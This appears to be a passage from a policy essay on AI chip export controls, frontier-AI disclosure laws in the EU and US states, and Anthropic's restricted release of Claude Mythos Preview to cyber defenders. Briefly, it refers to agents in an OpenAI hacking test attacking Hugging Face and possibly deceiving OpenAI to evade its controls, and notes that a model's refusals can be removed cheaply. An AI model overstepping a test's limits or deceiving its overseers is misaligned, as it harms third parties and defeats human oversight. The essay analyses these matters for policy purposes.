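A larger case followed in March 2026, when the department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of an NBC report, mentions the charge. At a rough price of $300,000 for an eight-chip server, that sum would buy more than 65,000 chips. If the charge is true, one group would have moved several times the think tank's lowest estimate for the whole trade in 2024.

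Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer, also faces allegations that it helped to supply China with restricted chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how these allegations became a political scandal when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. In its account, Huang resigned and returned 11 days later, Beijing denied trying to spy on him, and the scandal revived several bills that Congress had been considering for months.

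### What Chinese companies trained anyway

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known Chinese model from the period of controls. The company reported training it on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. The final training run took less than two months and would have cost about $5.6 million at ordinary rental prices, excluding earlier experiments. V3 is therefore evidence that the 2022 rule still let Chinese companies buy chips powerful enough to train a capable model, and that a good team can train one with about 2,000 of them.

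Chinese developers nonetheless say that they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its paper on V3.2, a later model, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's general knowledge to its having had less training than the leading closed models. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. These statements deserve some weight, because a Chinese company has little to gain by telling investors and customers that American controls are working.

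The lag of four to eight months doesn't show how much the controls matter, because without them it might have been two months or about the same. Chinese companies also had legally bought, rented and smuggled chips throughout this period, so nobody has yet seen what strict enforcement would do. In the longer run, strict enforcement could make the controls less effective by giving Chinese chipmakers more customers. Z.ai has said that it trained an image model entirely on Huawei's chips.

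### Checking where a chip is

A chip's maker usually can't tell where the chip ends up, which helps smugglers. **Location verification** would let the maker check roughly how far a chip is from a known place, say Singapore, using a computer there and a secret key inside the chip. The computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the computer times the reply. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away and can't be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away.

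Such a check shows which chip responded and roughly where it is, but not what its owner is computing. It also doesn't show whether an engineer in Hangzhou is using a chip in Malaysia over the internet. To find that out, the state still needs the data centre's customer records.

Sastry and colleagues discuss a **chip registry** that would record the owner and location of every advanced chip, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of plutonium. Inspectors could check it by sampling. If 5 per cent of the chips registered at a large data centre had disappeared, looking for 60 of them at random would give inspectors about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The registry would show governments how much computing power each company has, which is valuable commercial information and would need protection.

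**Limits built into the chip** would go further. A chip could be designed to communicate quickly with a small group of others but not with thousands, so its owner could run a model but not train a large one. Or it could require a new electronic permit every few months and slow down without one. Sastry and colleagues also consider requiring several parties to approve a risky training run, and monitoring that would let a regulator learn about a run without exposing the user's data. They warn that some of these ideas still need basic research.

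Giving a government more remote control over chips also gives more control to any intruder who steals its keys. In 2025 Nvidia argued against built-in off switches by citing the Clipper chip, the American government's failed attempt to build police access into telephones. Foreign buyers have similar objections. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a back door, which Nvidia denied.

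The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require chip tracking but not off switches. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals as ways to comply. Nvidia's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's own staff had told him the company could meet them. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use its tracking software. Three security firms that wrote to Congress in support of the bill would profit from it because they develop location technology.

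*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) discusses the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the law passed to require a security mechanism. Rehman objects that inspections would be "periodic", which doesn't mean unannounced. She has no legal training, but her objection is sensible, because a data centre that knows the inspection date can borrow chips for the day.

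The Chip Security Act now has a good chance of becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and also has provisions on remote access. The other, the Match Act, would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department clear authority over rented computing, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

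### Sixteen chips to run, tens of thousands to train

Even perfect tracking of chips would not solve the problem of models that already exist. For example, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, takes up 1.4 terabytes. Ten H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes each, have just enough memory for the weights. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, so it would be sensible to use two standard servers with eight chips each. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the sixteen chips would cost $48 an hour.

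Training a model can take far more chips than running one. xAI said it used Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 chips, to train Grok 4. The table compares running and training models on 750 H200s, about as many as the November rule lets a data centre provide to Chinese companies without a licence. It uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and assumes that the chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed.

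| Task | Computing needed | What 750 chips can do |
|---|---|---|
| Run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters | 16 chips per copy | Run 46 copies at once |
| Train a model like Kimi K2.5 | About 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations | Finish in about seven and a half months |
| Train a model like Grok 4 | About 5 × 10²⁶ operations | Finish in about 53 years |

The threshold is therefore well chosen for limiting the training of frontier models. A Chinese company could rent 750 chips in each of several data centres, but it couldn't easily combine them to train one model, because connecting the sites would make them count as a single site. Copies of a trained model can run without being connected to each other, so a company or a criminal group can spread them over as many places as it likes.

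The faster the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls, the less time chip controls can delay a developer. If a control halves the computing power a developer can use, and the amount needed falls threefold each year, the developer reaches that capability about seven and a half months later than it otherwise would. If the amount needed falls sixfold each year, the delay is less than five months. Even the shorter delay is worth having, particularly because the developers of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and their releases would also be postponed. Controls can also limit how many copies of a model a hostile state runs at once, which matters for a large campaign of cyberattacks.

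Export controls are a poor way to keep a fixed level of AI capability from people who want it. If smugglers tried to move 140,000 chips in a year and customs officers stopped 99.9 per cent of the chips, the remaining 140 would still be enough to run eight copies of the large model. Smaller models need fewer chips, and Sastry and colleagues warn that some narrow models could be dangerous despite using little computing power. They recommend leaving small-scale computing out of the controls, partly to protect privacy.

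## Laws on large AI developers in Europe and the United States

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating the companies that train the largest AI models. These developers are the second place in the chain where a state can act, because there are few of them and the authorities know where they are. The laws mainly require companies to disclose information such as how they assess catastrophic risks, what they found when they tested a new model and what has gone wrong since. Only the European law lets a regulator order a company to withdraw a model because it is dangerous.

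### Who has to do what

All four laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The American laws apply above 10²⁶. At $3 an hour for an H200 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed, 10²⁵ operations cost about $20 million and 10²⁶ about $200 million. The American laws place their heaviest duties only on a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

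| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations for systemic risk; lighter duties below | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million for the heavier duties | $500 million for the heavier duties | $500 million for the heavier duties |
| Disclosure | Technical documents, a summary of training data, risk assessments | Safety framework, report on each new model | Safety framework, report on each new model, registration | Safety framework (from 2028), report on each new model, registration |
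| Incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney General and an office of the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency |
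| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; separate penalties for failing to register | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; separately, $1,000 a day for failing to register |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, Commission's powers to enforce them in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

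The American laws are similar because New York and Illinois took many of their definitions from the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, was tougher. It would have forbidden large developers to release a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it would have covered some smaller models distilled from frontier ones. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, contains neither provision. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* notes that even this version is in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law.

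### What regulators learn

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also summarise the test results when it releases a model. The reports that go only to the authorities may be more useful. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. California and Illinois have the same rule. Companies use their best models internally before they sell them, so officials may hear about a new danger before the public knows about the model.

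The American laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion worth of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". This definition seems to exclude a criminal who has a model write an exploit and then attacks a hospital himself, even though GLM-5.3 has made that kind of misuse cheap.

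Another gap is the theft of a model's weights. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the New York law count such a theft as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. If spies copied a frontier model and no one was killed or injured as a result, the company wouldn't have to report the theft under either law, even though it might spread the model's abilities as widely as an open release.

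OpenAI may not even have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. Because the attack injured nobody, the laws would require a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The laws also exclude deception in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so lawyers could dispute whether this exclusion applies.

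Developers don't have to count the risk from information that is already public, unless it is available only from another AI model. This exception sensibly prevents a company from excusing a dangerous model by pointing out that an open-weight model gives the same advice.

None of these laws requires developers to hand over their customers' conversations, and they restrict ordinary people's liberty very little. Companies can black out trade secrets in what they publish. But the public learns less than the authorities do, because incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

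### What they can stop

The American laws require each large developer to write its own safety framework and follow it. They don't set a level of danger above which a company may not release a model. If a company's framework rules out releasing a model that helps novices make a virus, the company can be fined for releasing one anyway. But a company can write a lax framework, or loosen a strict one as long as it publishes its reasons within 30 days.

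The fines are also small. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns about every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company $600 million. In New York and Illinois, the fines for withholding reports apply only to large developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trains a model above the compute threshold still has to report incidents, but the Acts set no fine if it doesn't.

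In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This makes registration a little like a licence, but the statement consists of names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither Act lists a dangerous model as a reason to reject it. New York has been preparing to enforce its rules. The Attorney General announced a dedicated AI unit in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Hochul is also considering emergency off switches.

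Illinois has gone furthest in checking what companies write. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes its Act as the first in the United States to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company and must see the unredacted documents, though the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The auditor reports on whether the company has complied with the law. This should catch a company that ignores its own framework, but not one that follows a bad framework.

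Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a company, test its model and require it to reduce a serious risk. It can also tell the company to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it, and fine the company if it refuses. These powers are considerable for a closed model, because the company can quickly switch off European access.

### Government testers

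Officials can't judge a company's risk assessments without government experts who understand the models. The UK's AISI and the American CAISI have this expertise, but neither has a legal right to inspect an unreleased model. AISI is part of a government department and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and both rely on voluntary agreements with developers. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that every major American frontier developer had agreed to early access by the spring of 2026, through agreements with those three companies and updated deals with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, including some of unreleased models.

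An evaluator that depends on companies' invitations has good reason to stay on friendly terms with them. It also depends on its own government. CAISI has no permanent basis in law, and its previous director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer.

If one of these institutes finds something alarming, it can tell the developer, warn the rest of the government or publish the result, but it can't order anyone to delay a release. In practice a warning may be enough for a company that wants to keep its government contracts and its reputation. The US government also has a stronger option, since the Commerce Department runs export controls and has already used them to restrict foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. But the institutes have little leverage over a foreign developer that is about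 to publish its weights. If the two institutes' joint test of Kimi K3 had found that the model was as good at hacking as the frontier models, they could only have asked Moonshot to wait.

New York is setting up its own evaluator at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* says the evaluator will help the state review the safety frameworks that companies submit.

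### Washington's voluntary rules

The federal government has no comparable law. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which told officials to design a voluntary testing framework. The National Security Agency uses secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations.

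The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished, but it didn't release the document (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials met AI companies behind closed doors the next day, and people familiar with the meeting said Chinese open-weight models would be exempt (The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*). The exemption reportedly covers American open-weight models too (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

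The executive order contains no such exemption. It mentions neither open weights nor China, and it defines a covered model solely by its hacking ability. Any exemption must therefore come from the framework, which is unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether the unnamed sources described it correctly.

Exempting open-weight models may matter less than it sounds, because participation is voluntary and the exemption only means that their developers are not invited. Moonshot was never likely to send an unreleased model to the National Security Agency, and American officials can download and test a Chinese open-weight model as soon as it comes out. They do lose the month of warning before release, which is the only time when anyone could still change the decision to publish an open-weight model. That loss is real in the case of American open-weight developers, who might well have accepted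 the invitation.

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, defended the light approach by saying that regulation "would be obsolete 48 hours after" it was complete. That is a fair objection to detailed technical standards, but a duty to report an accident within 72 hours doesn't go out of date so easily.

On 29 September Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The external audit goes beyond what New York requires and starts sooner than the audits in Illinois. But the accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and no Chinese company signed it.

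### Kimi K3 under each law

When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, California's law was in force, but New York's and Illinois's were not. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on such models six days later.

Whether the laws cover K3 depends first on how much computing was used to train it. A common rule of thumb estimates this by multiplying the number of parameters used for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. It would therefore reach the European threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens and the American one after about 160 trillion. Its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, was trained on roughly 30 trillion. With the same amount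 of data, K3 would have taken about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly twice the European threshold and less than a fifth of the American one. Later training counts too, but it would have to use more than four times as much computing as the first run for K3 to reach the American threshold.

If this estimate is about right, the American laws don't cover K3, even though it scored close to the best American models in Moonshot's tests. If Moonshot distilled K3 from Anthropic's Fable model, as the White House claims, K3 also benefited from a lot of computing that Anthropic paid for and that Moonshot doesn't have to count.

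If Moonshot's next model crosses the American threshold, the New York law would apply even though the company is Chinese. The law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated in the state, and publishing weights for others to copy counts as deploying. Moonshot would have to publish a basic report on the model and report critical incidents. It could be fined only if it counted as a large developer, which depends on its revenue and that of any company that controls it. Alibaba reported in 2024 that it had bought about 36 per cent of Moonshot, and a court might have to decide whether a stake of that size amounts to control. Even if Moonshot did count as a large developer, the Attorney General would be trying to collect $1 million from a company in Beijing, and she couldn't order it to withdraw the model.

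Moonshot's K3 probably counts as a model with systemic risk under the EU AI Act. If so, Moonshot should have notified the Commission, assessed the risks and appointed a representative in the EU. The Act frees open-source models from some duties, but not if they pose a systemic risk. If Moonshot's turnover is below €500 million, the Commission could fine it up to €15 million. It could also tell Moonshot to stop selling access to K3 in Europe and to take the model's files off Hugging Face.

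After that, the Commission would struggle to go further. K3's licence gives Moonshot some control over large hosts. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* reports that companies earning more than $20 million a year from offering models as a service need a separate agreement with Moonshot before they can use K3 commercially. If Moonshot refused to sign, a reputable cloud company would probably drop the model. This would inconvenience thousands of businesses that rent K3 by the hour, but it wouldn't affect a criminal group that downloaded the 1.4-terabyte file in July and runs it on sixteen chips of its own.

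Most people who modify a model also fall outside these laws. The New York law covers developers who have used, or intend to use, at least the threshold amount of computing. European Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that amount.

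### When the threshold stays still

The two thresholds were reasonable guesses about which models might be dangerous, but training becomes more efficient every year. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about five times as much computing as the American threshold, while Kimi K2.5, which came out six months later and performed slightly better, stayed below even the lower European one. Apart from this difference in computing, lawmakers who thought Grok 4 worth watching had no obvious reason to ignore Kimi K2.5.

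Moonshot claims that K3 gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing as Kimi K2, a claim that The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* also reports. Companies often make such claims, and "intelligence" is hard to measure. But if this claim were true, a model that used to need 10²⁶ operations would now need only 4 × 10²⁵, and its developer would no longer have to report anything about it to California.

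Legislators could lower the threshold each year as the computing needed for a given capability falls. If it falls threefold a year, the American threshold would have to drop from 10²⁶ to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ within four years. At today's prices, a training run of that size costs around $2.6 million, which many start-ups and some university laboratories can afford. The state would then collect safety frameworks from hundreds of small teams, most doing harmless work. The revenue test would spare them the heaviest duties, but it would also spare Z.ai, whose 2025 revenue was far below $500 million.

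The AI Act handles this better than the American laws. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and it can designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or number of users justify it. The federal framework goes further and ignores computing altogether, since the National Security Agency looks only at what a model can do. This kind of test doesn't miss a dangerous model just because it was trained efficiently. But officials can apply it only once there is a model to test, whereas a company knows before training whether it will pass 10²⁶ operations. And if the standard stays at today's level of hacking ability, more developers will meet it every year, so the framework will also end up covering many small firms.

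### Why the laws aim at the frontier

Defenders of these laws can accept all this and reply that the laws are meant to ensure that somebody in government knows about a new danger when it first appears, not to keep old capabilities rare. New dangers usually appear first at a few rich companies because, as Pilz, Heim and Brown argued, whoever spends the most on training tends to reach each new capability first. If the frontier advances, a fixed threshold still covers the companies that matter, because the largest training runs keep getting larger. It will also cover some unimportant companies, but the revenue test exempts most of them from the expensive duties.

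The example of Claude Mythos Preview supports this reply. The jump in hacking ability that worried governments in April 2026 came from Anthropic, which is well above both the compute and the revenue thresholds. An open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview on difficult exploits four to five months later. An agency that reads quarterly summaries of what companies find in their own unreleased models could get most of those months as advance warning, and perhaps a few weeks more.

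Early warning helps only if the information moves quickly. New York's first annual report on incidents is due in January 2028 and Illinois's a year later, and both will leave out anything that might endanger public safety or expose a company's secrets. Officials may pass urgent warnings to other parts of government before then, but New York's law does not require them to. A hospital in Ohio benefits only if someone tells it which software to repair and it finishes the repairs before the next open-weight release.

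## Claude Mythos Preview: releasing a model to defenders first

Anthropic trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was better than almost any human at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 it let selected organisations use the model first, instead of selling it to everyone, to give them time to repair their software. The decision about who gets a new model, and in what form, is the third place in the chain, and here a company made it rather than a state.

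### Toner's adaptation buffer

Toner makes the best argument for a staggered release. Her "adaptation buffer" is the time between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when almost anyone can get it. The buffer exists because the first model with a new ability is expensive and usually closed, and open-weight developers have recently needed four to eight months to catch up. During those months, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

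She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can make it end later by keeping their best models private for a while. She supports this limited delay, though she opposes trying to deny access permanently. Researchers can also make the buffer start earlier by forecasting capabilities sooner. If a company learns in January that the model it will finish in March will be able to break into power grids, and warns the utilities then, the utilities gain two months to prepare without any restrictions.

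To defend against hacking, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models' skills into common defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. She says she isn't a security expert and offers these only as a sketch.

She also warns that the buffer may be too short. A new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer at all. Infrastructure operators might find it extremely hard to change how they work. If AI advances so fast that several such threats arrive together, she doesn't "particularly like our chances".

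Users are safe only if the buffer lasts longer than the repairs take. For a software flaw, somebody has to find it, confirm that it is real, tell the software's maker, write a fix and ship it, and then users have to install it. Mythos Preview made finding flaws very fast.

### What Anthropic found, and who got the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Automated tests had run the line containing another, a 16-year-old flaw in the video program FFmpeg, five million times without detecting it.

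Anthropic described flaws that the makers had already fixed. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the details of the flaw. Once Anthropic reveals those details, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that Anthropic had them in April.

Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it had no reliable way to prevent misuse. A request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's maker or an extortionist. The company planned to develop better safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

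Anthropic gave early access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. It named 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to scan their own programs and open-source ones, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

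Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source groups. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Partners agreed to share as much as they could of what they learned, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

No government was among the named partners. Anthropic said it was discussing the model's abilities with American officials. Britain's AISI found that the model was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries on 2 June, but it doesn't name the countries or say whether any other government could use the model.

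### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The results vary widely depending on who counts and what they count. Anthropic's own figures come from *Project Glasswing: An initial update*, published on 22 May 2026, and from a survey of partners whose results appear in Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

There are also two outside counts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) uses public vulnerability records, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) combines such records with Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it isn't disinterested either. In the table, "serious" means high or critical severity.

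| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 22 May | Serious flaws that partners found in their own software | More than 10,000 |
| Anthropic, 22 May | Suspected serious flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects | 6,202 suspected, 1,752 checked, 1,094 confirmed as serious; about 530 reported to maintainers, 75 patched |
| Anthropic's survey, according to Channel NewsAsia, October | Verified flaws of any severity at partners, April to July | At least 129,000 |
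| Epoch AI, July | Serious flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed in June | About 1,500, over 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview |
| VulnCheck, November | Suspected flaws of any severity in Anthropic's open-source ledger | 37,966 suspected, 217 marked as fixed |

The second row shows where the work piled up. If the unchecked flaws turned out to be serious as often as the checked ones, Mythos Preview had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, well within a buffer of several months, but there were far too many for the people available. If maintainers patched those 75 in the six weeks after the launch and continued at that pace, they would need almost six years to patch the rest.

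Anthropic expected the pace of fixes to improve, because software makers usually get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and most of that time hadn't passed. VulnCheck found little sign of improvement. Between 8 September and 2 November, the ledger gained nearly 12,000 suspected flaws and only 15 fixes.

Most of the 37,966 entries are only suspected flaws, so dividing the 217 fixes by that total doesn't show what share of real flaws were fixed. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity therefore goes too far in calling the numbers a "staggering failure". The ledger also seems to miss some fixes, since Garrity found 442 public vulnerability records that credit Anthropic, and it leaves out the partners' own software, where they found most of the verified flaws. Still, the 217 recorded fixes amount to about 4 per cent of the 5,500 flaws that Anthropic attributed to its own open-source scanning by October.

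Garrity also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and he doubts that the flaws were ever very dangerous. He may be right about many of them, but there would also be few attacks if the programme succeeded and makers repaired flaws before the public heard of them.

Companies that fixed their own code did much better than volunteers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two releases earlier. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) partly credits Mozilla's own improved methods of steering the models and filtering out false alarms. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that uses Anthropic's public models, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

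Epoch AI's count supports the view that something changed at large organisations. But it can't separate the effect of Mythos Preview from that of other models, and some users may not have repaired the flaws that were disclosed.

Open-source maintainers are often volunteers who have to work through reports from strangers, and many of those reports are worthless and written by AI. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as low-severity flaws, with nine still to assess. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic has acknowledged that it couldn't keep having people check every finding.

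Anthropic has responded with a $35 million fund for open-source developers, which it pays out in credits for using Claude, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The credits can help volunteers write fixes, but they don't pay volunteers for their time. In October, Anthropic also launched an opt-in automated scanning service for maintainers. VulnCheck objects that maintainers still have to check the findings themselves.

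### From a written fix to a protected user

A security fix protects users only after they install it. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* gives a median of 19 days between a fix appearing in Firefox's public code and its release to users. Businesses can take weeks or months longer to install an update. Attackers can study the fix during this delay, which security researchers call the patch gap.

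Few attackers used to have the skill to exploit the gap. But when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, it built working attacks from 8 of them. It did the same with 8 of 21 fixes for Windows, even though Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. A programme that produces thousands of fixes therefore also gives attackers thousands of hints about how to attack those who are slow to update.

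Attackers no longer need a closed model to build browser exploits. Epoch AI showed this in October 2026 by using an open model, GLM-5.3, to build attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Ament and colleagues report that the fastest attempt took 12 hours and that no provider's safeguards intervened, including those of GLM's developer, Z.ai.

The $1,000 doesn't include preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work altogether, so the first criminal to try this would have to spend much more than $1,000. But the preparation only has to be done once, and criminals sell tools to one another. A similar budget wasn't enough to defeat Chrome, though the researchers think better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. They told Mozilla about a flaw that had helped the recent attacks, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October.

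Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week. That is a big improvement on 19 days but still too slow to beat an attacker who needs two days. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship. The drawback for open-source projects is that outsiders can't check a change they can't see, but hiding a fix for a few days seems a reasonable trade-off.

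Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* is more hopeful, saying that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about.) For years, the post explains, the most that software makers could do was raise the cost of attacks until only the richest attackers could afford them. If a model can find nearly every flaw in a program, the program's maker can hope to remove them all.

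Firefox is a good test of this hope, and models are still finding flaws in it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), a newer OpenAI model found 81 more flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, after several earlier models had searched the code. Mozilla has shipped fixes for many of them. Each round may leave fewer flaws for the next model to find, but programmers also keep adding new code, which may contain new flaws.

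### Hospitals, water companies and small agencies

None of the partners Anthropic named in April was a hospital, a utility or a public agency. In June Anthropic conceded that power, water and healthcare hadn't been well represented in the first group, and it included all three in the expansion. That was eight weeks after the April announcement and less than three months before GLM-5.3 came out.

Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Prioritising organisations by that number is a sensible way to share out a scarce tool, but a hospital that serves 300,000 people will never qualify, even though an attack could close its emergency department. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. Its programme had about 200 members after the expansion, so it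 reached roughly one in a thousand of them at best.

Being left out mattered less than it seems from these numbers, at least for finding flaws. A small town's water department doesn't have the source code of the software that runs its pumps, so it couldn't have done much with Mythos Preview. It depends on its supplier to find and fix flaws, and many of the new partners in June were suppliers of this kind.

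The water department mainly lacks people to install the updates and test that the pumps still work afterwards. CyberScoop quotes a joint report by the security organisations Cloud Security Alliance, SANS and OWASP, which found that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI. Toner's list begins with training and support for infrastructure operators, but Glasswing was mainly a programme for software makers. Each fix they produced created more work for everyone who had to install it.

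### How the head start ended

Withholding a model from the market gives defenders time only until a competitor sells something similar. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI grouped with Mythos Preview in the April jump in hacking ability, was publicly available by June.

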